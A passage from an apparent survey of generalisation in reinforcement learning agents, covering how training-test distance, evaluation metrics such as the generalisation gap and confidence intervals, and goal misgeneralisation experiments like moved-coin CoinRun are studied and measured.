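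Meng and colleagues also trained agents on four multi-turn games. Training on FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid safely, raised the score on that game from 0.3 to 97.7 but lowered the score on the sliding-tile game 2048 from 0.2 to −2.5. Training on 2048 raised the FrozenLake score to 26.0. They suggest that agents trained on FrozenLake learn to make cautious local moves, which are a poor strategy when the whole board has to be rearranged.

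### Gains across benchmarks

The clearest contrary evidence comes from a much larger model, with 122 billion parameters, which Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI trained on 363 long tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and web browsers. The model first imitated successful attempts by another model and then learned by reinforcement. It improved on all five outside benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before (%) | After (%) |
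|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks from the training environment | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 22.2 | 31.8 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| BFCL-V4 (calling software functions) | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software) | 20.5 | 26.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 44.9 | 47.7 |

The two software benchmarks are the most interesting because the training contained no software engineering tasks. After training, the model also ran formal tests in 73% of its SWE-Bench Pro attempts, up from 37.5%, and added about a quarter as many lines of code as before. Habits like checking the result are useful in many kinds of work, which would explain why training on spreadsheets could help with programming.

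It is less clear how far these benchmarks were from the training. The training tasks reused some tools from Toolathlon, the outside benchmark with the largest gain, and included work in a command-line terminal, which Terminal-Bench 2 tests. The agent may also have improved partly by trying harder, because the training gave low-scoring attempts a minimum reward for using tools and finishing normally. The experiment didn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of imitation, and it consisted of a single training run without confidence intervals.

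Several of the same researchers had reported similar gains earlier in the year. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, trained a model in a detailed simulation of a customer support organisation. The model's pass rate on held-out tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, and it gained 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside benchmarks. They credit the environment's quality, diversity and realism, whereas Liu and colleagues found that realism was not a main factor. Neither experiment varied realism alone, so the findings don't directly contradict each other.

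Yu and colleagues tested small deviations in a more controlled way, by comparing pairs of services that had appeared together in training with new pairs of familiar services. Success rates rose on both, but less on the new pairs at every model size. The gains were 28 points on pairs seen in training and 16 on new pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model, 30 and 24 for the 4-billion-parameter model, and 6.7 and 5.3 for the smallest model.

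Yu and colleagues also trained their agents on tasks that needed at most 14 tool calls and then tested them on tasks that needed 24 to 28. The two larger models passed a larger share of the checks on these long tasks as training progressed, but the smallest model's share fell late in training. The measure includes credit for partly finished tasks, and Yu and colleagues say it doesn't show that the agents can reliably complete much longer tasks.

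Distance thus seems to matter when researchers change one thing and keep the rest fixed, as *The Generalization Spectrum* also found with programming problems. When the whole environment changes, its similarity to the training environment has been a much poorer predictor of performance. Most of the gains come from training on many kinds of task, and most of the losses from training in a single environment or subject. This difference in the variety of training may explain more of the disagreement between results than distance does, although the experiments also differ in model size and training method.

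### Whether these gains count as generalisation

After training in ALFWorld, Xi and colleagues' 7B model scored 92.0 in that environment. Its score on WebShop rose from 28.6 before training to 34.3. Under the broad definition, this gain shows a modest ability to handle a different situation, provided WebShop was outside the model's prior experience. François-Lavet and colleagues would call it transfer, because WebShop doesn't belong to the distribution of training tasks. By NIST's definition, the agent isn't robust, because it didn't maintain its level of performance. Witty and colleagues would reserve "generalisation" for cases closer to moving from easy to hard tasks within one environment.

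Kirk and colleagues' definition fits how the researchers ran the test, and an agent that acts only by producing text almost automatically meets the requirement of a shared set of actions. But the definition also rules out any earlier data from the test environment, and nobody outside the model's developer can confirm that the pretraining text contained none.

### A test of whether distance predicts failure

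To settle whether distance predicts failure, researchers would need agents with a complete public training record, including the training text. They would need to fix their distance measure before seeing any results, then test the agents at many distances, changing factors one at a time and then together. Müller-Brockhausen and colleagues' generator could supply the test tasks.

They would also have to separate distance from difficulty by checking that another agent can do well in each test environment after training there, as Witty and colleagues did in Amidar. Several training runs for each model would show which differences are larger than chance would produce.

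The measure would pass if it predicted losses in new environments better than difficulty and the model's earlier score do, and if it worked for models and training orders that the researchers hadn't used to design it. A measure based only on the two environments fails for BabyAI and WebShop, where the 3B and 7B models moved in opposite directions, so a better measure would have to depend on the agent as well. Chollet's developer-aware difficulty does, but nobody can compute it. Liu and colleagues' count of steps per attempt is cruder, but it also depends on the agent, since it measures how long a particular model takes to solve the tasks. Researchers could measure it in a new environment before any training there.

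## Which scores measure generalisability

Even with a good measure of distance, researchers would still have to choose a score for the agent's test performance. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026), a paper on drone racing, notes that the field has no consensus on how to measure generalisation. The two most common scores are the average return on unseen instances and the generalisation gap, and they can rank the same agents in opposite orders.

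### The gap and the test return

For a policy π, the generalisation gap is

GenGap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test)

where R(π, C) is the policy's average return over the environment instances in the set C. The table gives invented figures for three parcel robots.

| Robot | Training return | Test return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Moderate | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Random | −1.10 | −1.10 | 0 |

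The strong robot has the highest test return and the random one the lowest, but ranking them by the gap between training and test return reverses the order. The random robot has no gap because it learned nothing in training that could stop working in the test.

The test return is useful because it estimates how well the robot will perform in a new warehouse. The estimate is good if the test warehouses resemble the ones where the robot will work. Kirk and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning benchmarks are often very unlike the eventual use, and that an algorithm's performance can vary greatly with its settings and the task. Someone choosing an algorithm for a new setting may therefore care more about how much its performance drops when conditions change than about its exact benchmark score.

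If each robot lost twice as much return in a real warehouse as it did in the test, the strong robot's return would fall to 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 and the moderate robot's to 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25. The moderate robot, which has the smaller gap, would then be the better choice. But this assumes that losses grow in proportion, and the evidence on distance gives little reason to expect that.

The gap also helps researchers working on one part of the problem. A method might shrink the gap only by lowering the training return, without changing the test return. It could still be valuable when combined with a method that raises the training return, as long as the two don't interfere.

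Kirk and colleagues recommend prioritising test performance, on benchmarks built around a specific difficulty such as visual distractions or rare rewards. They would use the gap between training and test performance as a secondary measure, to break ties or to inform users who need assurance more than a high average. This order makes sense because a robot that performs well in testing is no less useful to its owner for having done even better in training.

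### Easier and harder test instances

The gap can also mislead when the test instances are easier or harder than the training ones. If the test warehouses have shorter aisles, the strong robot might still earn 0.70 despite wrong turns it never took in training, and its gap would be 0. If the aisles are longer, even a robot that handles new layouts perfectly will have a positive gap.

Keshari recommends running a random policy on both sets of instances as a check, which takes little compute. In Heist, the Procgen game in which trained agents scored slightly below random play on new levels, the agents trained for 8 million steps averaged 4.42 on their training levels, 1.54 higher than on new levels. The random policy's gap on the same levels was 0.39, and subtracting it leaves 1.15. About a quarter of the original gap may reflect easier training levels, although the difference between the two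 random scores is small enough to be chance.

The same agents had a smaller gap, 0.71, when they always took their most probable action instead of sampling. But they solved only about 5% of new levels this way, compared with 29% when sampling and 32% for random play. Their average return was also below the random policy's on both training and new levels, so the policy with the smaller gap was much worse.

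Random play is a weak reference, because a change can make an instance harder for a skilled agent without affecting a random one. A stronger check is to train another agent on the test instances, as Witty and colleagues did in Amidar. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, turn this comparison into a score for language models, the Oracle Performance Gap:

OPG = (P_oracle − P_train) / P_oracle

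P_oracle and P_train are both accuracies on a benchmark's test questions. P_oracle is the accuracy of a model trained on those same questions, and P_train is the accuracy of a model trained on the benchmark's ordinary training questions. Across four benchmarks and two model sizes, reinforcement learning gave gaps between −0.8% and 1.1%. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the larger model's accuracy rose from 68.8% before training to 74.0% after training on either set of questions. When models learned by imitating worked solutions instead, the gaps ranged from 4.7% to 36%.

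Chen and colleagues conclude that it is no longer enough for test questions to be unseen. However, a model that generalises well within one source of questions should also have a gap near zero. The oracle is also a weak upper bound, since it still got about a quarter of the MATH questions wrong after training on them. Still, the result shows that these test sets can't distinguish a model that has practised on the test from one that hasn't.

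### Training somewhere other than the test environment

Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, found that an agent sometimes does better in an environment if it trains in a different one. The title refers to tennis players, who might prepare better for a windy outdoor match by practising indoors.

The researchers wrote simple versions of PacMan, Pong and Breakout, small enough for a program to list every state and calculate every transition probability. They added random noise to these probabilities and rescaled them to sum to 1, which made some normally impossible moves possible. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 in the low setting and 0.5 in the high one. By also varying the boards and the behaviour of the ghosts and paddles, they produced 60 environments, of which 33 were versions of PacMan, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout.

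Each comparison tested two groups of agents in a noisy game, one trained in that game and the other trained without noise. The agents trained for 1,000 episodes, with ten test episodes after every ten of training, and the researchers averaged the results over 500 agents. In several environments across all three games, the agents trained without noise earned more in the noisy game than those trained in it. The differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

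The effect also occurred without added noise. Agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ghosts. But on some boards, the agents trained in the test environment did better, as one would expect.

Bono and colleagues link the difference to exploration. Where the noise-free agents did as well or better, both groups had mostly tried the same actions in the same states. Where they did worse, the groups had explored more differently. The correlation between exploration and the difference in reward was modest, at 0.43 in PacMan and 0.26 in Pong. (With the difference in reward defined as the paper defines it, a positive correlation would mean the opposite of this explanation, so the definition probably contains a slip.)

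These agents stored their estimates in a table, mostly without neural networks. One of the two algorithms, Q-learning, in theory finds the best policy for its training environment if it tries every action in every state often enough. The agents trained in noise had therefore probably not learned everything they could, even though their returns had levelled off. Bono and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only Atari games and that the effect may not extend to deep reinforcement learning. Their results still show that an agent trained in the test environment is a reference point rather than an upper limit.

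### One policy for every instance

Some tests penalise an agent for lacking information it was never given. Irpan and Song (2019) propose a principle that rules out such tests in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*: a single policy should be optimal in every training and test instance. Image classification meets this condition automatically, because a picture of a dog still shows a dog when the brightness changes. CoinRun meets it when only the background textures change, because the best moves stay the same.

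A policy that uses only the current observation can't adapt to a change in dynamics that the observation doesn't reveal. In many simulated robot tasks, for example, the agent observes only the positions and velocities of its joints. Gravity affects how fast the velocities change, but a single observation doesn't show this. The policy must therefore act the same way under weak and strong gravity, even though the best actions differ.

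In the discussion of robustness, the fast policy earned 0.7 on dry floors and −1.1 on wet ones, while the cautious policy earned 0.4 on both. Suppose these are the only policies available and wet and dry floors look the same through the robot's camera. If all the training floors are dry, a perfect learner will choose the fast policy and then crash on wet floors, with a generalisation gap of 1.8. It had no way to know that it should slow down, because it never saw a wet floor in training and couldn't recognise one in the test.

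Training on equal numbers of dry and wet floors makes the cautious policy the better choice, with an average of 0.4 compared with −0.2. A robot that could recognise the floor would drive fast on dry floors and cautiously on wet ones, for an average of 0.55. The difference of 0.15 arises because the robot can't tell which floor it is on, and no training method can remove it.

Irpan and Song describe two ways to handle a hidden parameter such as friction. Designers can add it to the observation, for example by giving the robot a friction sensor, or give the policy a memory so that it can infer the friction from the results of its earlier actions. In *Recent RL Papers I've Worked On*, Irpan (2019) likewise advises designers who change the dynamics to make the change observable to the policy.

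Memory only partly fixes the problem, because a robot that has to skid once to discover a wet floor can't match one with a friction sensor. The principle then holds only if "optimal" means the best possible with the same observations. Friction is also hidden in real warehouses, so a test that breaks the principle may be realistic. Irpan and Song accept that the policy with the best average may be good enough when the aim is robustness. In that case, it is fair to judge the robot without a sensor against 0.4 rather than 0.55.

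### Averages and thresholds

Suppose robot A earns a return of 0.5 in each of ten new warehouses, while robot B earns 0.9 in eight of them and −1.1 in the other two, where it hits a shelf. Both average 0.5. If success means a return above 0.4, A succeeds in all ten warehouses and B in eight. If the threshold is 0.6, A succeeds in none and B still succeeds in eight.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found similar differences hidden by an average in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, a study of cloud computing. They trained agents to choose how many copies of an online service to run as demand changed. Each copy costs money, but running too few makes the service slow. The agents trained for 50,000 steps on a "variable" workload, in which demand rose and fell at random, and then handled five other workloads without further training. The table shows the average number of steps, out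 of 240, on which the service missed its targets for speed or errors. PPO and SAC are the two algorithms from the relay experiments. The rule-based controller is a fixed formula that adjusts the number of copies to keep processors about 70% busy.

| Workload | PPO | SAC | Rule-based | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable (used in training) | 12.6 | 1.9 | 10.8 | 115.7 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
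| Periodic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 152.3 |
| Ramp (steady rise) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 216.2 |
| Bursty | 13.7 | 8.1 | 30.0 | 33.4 |
| Flash (sudden spike) | 19.1 | 18.9 | 15.0 | 68.8 |
| Average without the training workload | 6.6 | 5.4 | 9.0 | 94.2 |

PPO met its targets throughout on three unseen workloads and missed them at some steps on the other two. Its average of 6.6 missed steps isn't typical of any of the five. Some of the unseen workloads were easier, so this average is about half of PPO's 12.6 on the training workload, which makes the agent appear to do better on unfamiliar demand. The constant workload is a weak test, since even random choices missed the targets on only 0.1 steps. The zeros on the periodic and ramp workloads are much stronger evidence, because random choices missed the targets on more than 150 steps there.

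The count of missed targets also leaves out cost. The rule-based controller was cheaper than PPO and SAC on every workload. On bursty demand, PPO missed 54% fewer targets than the rule but cost 24% more. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning helps most where demand is unpredictable and missed targets are expensive. On the flash workload, however, the rule missed fewer targets than either agent.

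Meulemans and colleagues would require an agent to exceed a threshold on almost all test tasks, because otherwise high scores on some tasks can make up for failures on others. For a continuous score, they suggest averaging only the lowest results. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports three figures alongside the mean: the worst run, the average of the worst fifth, and the share of runs above a threshold. The first two are both 0.5 for robot A and −1.1 for robot B.

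Repeated attempts at the same instance can reveal that an agent is unreliable on it. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, counts how many tasks an agent passes at least once in three attempts and how many it passes all three times. An agent with an 80% chance of passing each independent attempt has a 99% chance of passing at least once but only a 51% chance of passing all three times.

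Thresholds also have a drawback, because somebody has to choose them. *Claw-Eval* ranked agents by how many tasks they passed every time, using a pass mark of 0.75, then repeated the ranking with other marks. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, agreement with the original ranking was 0.93 at a mark of 0.80 and 0.74 at 0.90. A threshold also ignores how far above or below it a result falls. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* keeps some of this information by giving a drone 0 for failing to complete a track and a score based on its speed for completing one. But it then averages these scores, so very fast laps can still hide failures.

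In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) avoid choosing one threshold by plotting the share of runs that exceed each possible score. Robot A's curve stays at 100% until a score of 0.5 and then drops to zero. Robot B's curve drops to 80% at −1.1 and stays there until 0.9. The curves cross, so neither robot is better at every threshold, and each owner can read off the share of runs that exceed the return they need.

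Averages can also hide differences between easy and hard tasks. Chen and colleagues trained five copies of a model, each on mathematics problems of a different difficulty level, and tested every copy on all five levels. The copies' average scores were nearly identical, but those trained on hard problems also did well on easy ones, while those trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones.

### Few runs and lucky choices

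Training involves chance, so training the same algorithm twice produces two different agents. Much current practice for dealing with this comes from Agarwal and colleagues. They ran five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then drew small samples of those runs to see what a typical paper would have reported. With the three to ten runs that most papers used, the median score varied enough to change conclusions about which algorithm was better. A reliable median took 50 to 100 runs per game, which most research groups can't afford.

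Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend reporting confidence intervals instead of single figures. To calculate an interval, a program picks runs at random for each game, allowing repeats, and recalculates the overall score many times. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. When they applied their methods to published comparisons on Procgen, many algorithms presented as improvements had only a 50–70% chance of beating the older algorithm on a randomly chosen game. For one pair, the chance was 40–50%.

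They also recommend the interquartile mean, because it is less sensitive to a few extreme results and needs fewer runs than the median. But extreme results may be the important ones for generalisation. The interquartile mean leaves out robot B's two collisions, which fall within the bottom quarter of its ten results, so robot B scores 0.9, far above robot A's 0.5. Agarwal and colleagues' plots of the whole distribution would show the collisions, so there is good reason to publish them alongside the interquartile mean.

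Ten runs per game can be enough for a confidence interval when a benchmark combines many games, but a single environment may need more. In an example from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), four types of confidence interval based on 10 runs missed the true average. It took about 20 runs to get accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 to get an accurate average. Zhang and colleagues trained each algorithm only five times, and PPO missed an average of 12.6 targets on the training workload, with a standard deviation of 12.8, so small differences, such as those between PPO and SAC on flash demand, mean very little.

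An owner choosing between two finished robots doesn't need to know how a second round of training would turn out, but the choice of test instances still matters. Keshari compared two types of network on Heist with three random draws of levels. The p-value for the difference in their returns on new levels ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so a researcher who used one draw could have reported a significant difference or none, depending on the draw.

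Reporting only the best of several results overstates an agent's skill, because the best result is partly luck. Some Atari papers reported the highest score an agent reached at any point in training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored an older algorithm, DER, in a similar way, it did far better than CURL, a newer algorithm that had appeared to beat it.

Tuning on the test set has the same effect. Suppose engineers try 20 settings for the parcel robot, all with a true test return of 0.4, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best measured return will be about 0.59 on average, although no setting is better than any other. Engineers can avoid this by choosing settings on a separate validation set and using the test warehouses only once, after all the choices are final.

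### Predicting the score from an agent's weights

Running an agent in hundreds of unseen environments takes time. In *Leveraging weights signals*, Moulin, François-Lavet and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how well an agent would do there from its network weights alone. They trained many agents, measured each one's average reward in unseen environments, and trained a second network to predict that score. One version of the predictor took the weights directly as input and processed them much like an image. The other used summary statistics for each layer, such as the variance and the largest weight.

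In Minigrid, a set of simple mazes, the correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.94 for the first version and 0.89 for the second. In CoinRun, with 3,000 agents each trained on 20 levels, the correlations were 0.42 and 0.57, so even the second version accounts for only about a third of the variation in the agents' measured scores (0.57² ≈ 0.32).

Moulin and colleagues then added a term to the training algorithm to favour weights with a high predicted score. They tried several strengths for this term and kept the one that improved generalisation most. Averaged over 30 agents, the new version outperformed the original in unseen environments in both games. They ran the final tests on different environments from those used to build the predictor, but the comparison is fair only if the final tests were also separate from the tests used to choose the strength.

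The predictor depends on ordinary testing, because it is trained on agents whose scores researchers have already measured. It may also partly detect how much an agent learned in training, because it predicts average reward, not the gap, and an agent that learned little would score low for that reason alone. It could quickly screen similar agents, but there is no evidence that it works for other network designs or games.

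### What makes two agents comparable

Two agents' scores are comparable only if both agents faced the same test instances under the same conditions. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) lists the conditions for one family of games, including the available actions, what the agent observes, the length of an episode and the reward function. It also says researchers should declare any additional information an agent used in training or testing. Developers should report an agent's prior experience as fully as they can and, if it has memory, what it kept between episodes. Keshari adds that researchers should test one fixed version of the agent, state how it chooses its actions, and set the random draw of levels and the statistical tests before the analysis.

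If the agents trained on different instances, their test returns are still comparable, but the gaps between their training and test returns aren't directly comparable, because one agent's training instances may have been easier. A claim about transfer also requires a comparison with an agent that didn't have the earlier training. Even a carefully measured return can't rule out that an agent earned it for the wrong reason.

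For the parcel robot, a useful report might read as follows (the figures are invented):

- **Training:** 200 simulated warehouses, with settings chosen on 50 others.
- **Test:** 100 new warehouses from the same generator, used once. The robot has a camera but no friction sensor, its weights stay fixed, and it clears its memory after each delivery.
- **Average return:** 0.70 in training and 0.45 in the test, a gap of 0.25. A random policy earns −1.10 on both sets.
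- **Failures:** the return exceeds 0.3 in 92 of the 100 test warehouses, and the ten worst average −0.8.
- **Uncertainty:** over 20 training runs, the 95% confidence interval for the average test return is 0.41 to 0.49.

A researcher comparing training algorithms would look first at the average test return and its confidence interval, but a buyer who needs a robot for one warehouse full of glass would start with the failures.

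## Whether skilled pursuit of the wrong goal counts as generalisation

Suppose the loading dock was at the north wall of every warehouse where the parcel robot trained. The robot would have earned the same return whether it learned to take parcels to the dock or to the north wall. In a new warehouse with the dock at the south end, it copes with the layout well enough to find the right shelf and steer round the forklifts, but it sets the parcel down by the north wall and waits there until the episode ends, so the parcel isn't delivered.

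In goal misgeneralisation, an agent stays capable in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Whether such an agent generalises depends on what "handling" a situation means.

### CoinRun with the coin moved

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) gave the first demonstrations of skilled pursuit of the wrong goal in deep reinforcement learning, in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 ordinary levels of OpenAI's CoinRun, where the coin is always at the far right, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random but reachable place. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin, though they sometimes ran into it by accident.

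Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right did nearly as well, at 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small lead may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, they found the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

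Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the training levels. As this share rose, fewer test runs ended at the far right without the coin, and even 2% made a large difference.

The share of training levels that must distinguish the intended goal from its rival depends on the task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three small maze games, including one where a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In two of the games, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until that share reached about 10%. In the third, about 1% was enough.

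### Failures of capability and failures of goal

Koch and colleagues separated two ways of failing. In a failure of capability, the CoinRun agent dies or gets stuck, so it reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. In a failure of goal, it reaches the end but misses the coin. The 2022 version of their work, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, gives a change in the contrast of the agent's images as one possible cause of a failure of capability.

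Armstrong and colleagues write the definition of goal misgeneralisation in terms of two reward functions. R is the true reward, R′ is a rival, and π^R and π^R′ are policies that maximise them. For a trained policy π,

in training: π ≈ π^R′ ≈ π^R

in the test: π ≈ π^R′, but π^R′ ≉ π^R

In CoinRun, R rewards getting the coin and R′ rewards reaching the right-hand end of the level. Saying an agent "has" the goal R′ means only that this description helps predict its behaviour. Koch and colleagues don't assume the network represents the goal anywhere.

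Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the agent must also be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test. They provisionally count a model as capable of a task if it would need only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. Under this definition, an agent that runs past the coin but could never learn to turn back for it would count as a failure of capability.

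Shah and colleagues produced both failures in one agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, and in training it could follow an expert bot that visited them correctly. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent navigated well but followed the bot and collected repeated penalties. Standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so the agent's skill made the result worse.

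These failures can produce the same low test return, so the return doesn't show which one occurred. The robot that waits at the north wall for the rest of a 100-second episode has a return of −1, and so does a robot that circles the first aisle for 100 seconds. The circling robot needs more practice at finding its way. The robot at the north wall needs training warehouses with the dock in other places, because more practice in the old ones might only get it to the wall faster.

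### Tests that separate one goal from another

Engineers can tell the failures apart with a test in which the intended goal and other possible goals require different actions. Moving the coin distinguishes "get the coin" from "go to the end", but it does not rule out other goals. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, or simply moving right.

To test whether the agent had learned to "move right" or "go to the wall", Koch and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 runs and went through it every time, which fits "move right" but not "go to the wall". Yet the network's estimate of future reward was highest just before the wall, and a coin's presence made no clear difference to it. The agent's actions and its estimates therefore pointed to different wrong goals, so engineers who looked only at the estimates would have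 predicted its behaviour incorrectly.

Koch and colleagues also tried to calculate whether a policy was goal-directed. In a grid world, they compared the probability of a path under a policy heading for some square with its probability under a policy that only reacted to the cell in front of it. The method gave a 0.9999 probability of goal-directedness for scripted paths to the correct goal and to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random. It can therefore recognise competence, but someone still has to check whether the goal is the right one. It also becomes impractical in large environments.

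A test of which goal an agent pursues needs a baseline because agents can reach objects by accident, as they did with the coins. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze, then offered them two other objects. They measured preference by which object an agent reached first, and capability by how long it took. A trained agent needed about 4 steps, compared with 96 for a random agent. Agents on their way to the line stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated choosing an object in 80% of runs as a full preference.

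Most of the first 100 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a yellow line went for a yellow gem rather than a red line, which suggests that they had learned the colour and not the shape. But when the line was green, many chose the line and others chose the gem. The agents differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the result to the way computers store yellow, as a mixture of red and green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line through either colour channel, and nothing in training favours one over the other. Two agents with the same training procedure and equal skill can therefore pursue different things in the test.

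### Goals left over from earlier training

If an agent trains on several tasks in turn, its behaviour in a new situation may depend on all of them. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this with 108 agents in simple mazes. Each training stage lasted 3 million steps and rewarded the agent for reaching one object, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had one stage and 96 had two, and each agent had a different combination of goals.

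The researchers then put every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They made 24 objects from four colours and six shapes, some of which no agent had seen in training. Each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs.

The agents chose between two objects fairly consistently, although their training gave no guidance on how to choose. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent. These scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs that weren't close to a tie.

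Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour, and the cross had the strongest effect. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly favoured red. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents mostly followed colour, so neither result supports a general rule about which feature an agent will learn.

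Features of the first goal also kept influencing the agent after the second stage, even when the second goal didn't share them. When the two goals shared a feature, its influence grew, and the agent learned less about the new feature.

Brown and Young's method for predicting these effects, latent policy gradients, simulates training with ten numbers instead of the network's 4.8 million weights. An object with features φ has the value

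v(φ) = φ · Sw

Here φ marks which colour and shape the object has, w holds the ten numbers, and S is a matrix that describes how strongly the network learns each feature and how far it confuses one with another. The predicted probability that the agent reaches object a rather than object b or neither is

P(a) = exp(v(a)) / (exp(v(a)) + exp(v(b)) + 1)

In a training stage with goal g and no other object, w moves until the goal's value reaches a fixed level, 1/τ:

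w_new = w + [(1/τ − v(g)) / ‖Sᵀg‖²] Sᵀg

As a simplified example, suppose the network learns all features equally well without confusing them, every feature's value starts at 0, and 1/τ is 1.4 (close to the fitted 1.43). Training on a red cross then gives red and cross a value of 0.7 each. If the next goal is a red ring, red already supplies 0.7 of the 1.4 needed, so training adds only the remaining 0.7, split equally between red and ring.

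| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ring only | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.7 |

The agent that trained last on a red ring still values crosses more than rings. Offered a blue cross and a blue ring, it would reach the cross first in about 45% of episodes and the ring first in 32%. This preference could not be detected from its returns on red rings.

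For the main test of the method, Brown and Young added agents that had trained with a second, irrelevant object in the maze, for a total of 298. They used one set of 57 fitted parameters for all the agents. Excluding near ties, the method correctly picked the object that the agent reached more often in 87.7% of cases, or 79.0% when they disregarded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last training stage was correct in 77.3% and 71.7% of cases, respectively. Ignoring only the order of the stages lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so order matters in particular cases but explains little of the overall variation.

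These percentages come from the same agents the researchers used to fit the method. The method did almost as well on held-out agents, with an average error of 0.153, compared with 0.151 on the agents used for fitting and 0.368 for a uniform guess. When they fitted it only to agents with one training stage, its error on agents with two was 0.185, about half that of a uniform guess. The evidence covers one type of network, one algorithm and one kind of maze. Brown and Young also trained each agent with a single random seed, which is a serious limitation given how much the seed alone affected results in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments.

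### The case that the agent generalised

One can argue that the CoinRun agent did generalise and that its training was ambiguous. Running right earned the full reward in every training level, and the agent successfully applied what it had learned to new levels. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem unreasonable to expect an agent to pick out the coin when the coin was always at the end of the level during training. In another experiment, they trained agents to find a yellow gem, then made them choose between a yellow star and a red gem. The agents almost always chose the star, which would be wrong only if the designer had intended otherwise.

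*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the problem formally. Suppose the intended goal and a rival goal have the same optimal policies in every training situation, but the rival's optimal policies do very badly on the intended goal in some situation outside training. An agent that skilfully pursues the rival goal everywhere then behaves optimally throughout training, so a training method that can produce any capable agent with optimal training behaviour can produce this one.

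Armstrong and colleagues' experiment suggests that an agent pursuing the wrong goal may be missing very little information. Their company's algorithm used images from 50 levels with moved coins, without any rewards, to produce two possible reward functions. A person chose between them, supplying one bit of information. After 100,000 steps of practice with the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of new levels. Some of the gain may come from this practice, which Kirk and colleagues' definition of generalisation wouldn't allow.

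On this view the CoinRun agent is generalisable, and its designers are at fault for the levels they chose. But not every such failure can be blamed on ambiguous training. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields for protection. Its training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, when it could have been collecting apples. Training had rewarded it for apples and never for shields, so it had been given the information it needed. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included times without monsters, behaved as intended.

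Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain how training can leave an agent pursuing the wrong goal. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and only 1% of training levels separate the two goals, an agent that always pursues the wrong one loses at most 0.01 in average return. Training that stops once the agent's return is within 0.01 of the best possible may never correct this. They had some success with methods that concentrate training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. In the game with cheese in the corner, these methods produced the intended behaviour when 1% of levels separated the goals, whereas ordinary training needed 10%. In a more complex game with keys and chests, one of the methods did worse than ordinary training because its estimate of the best possible return was inaccurate.

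### The case for requiring the intended goal

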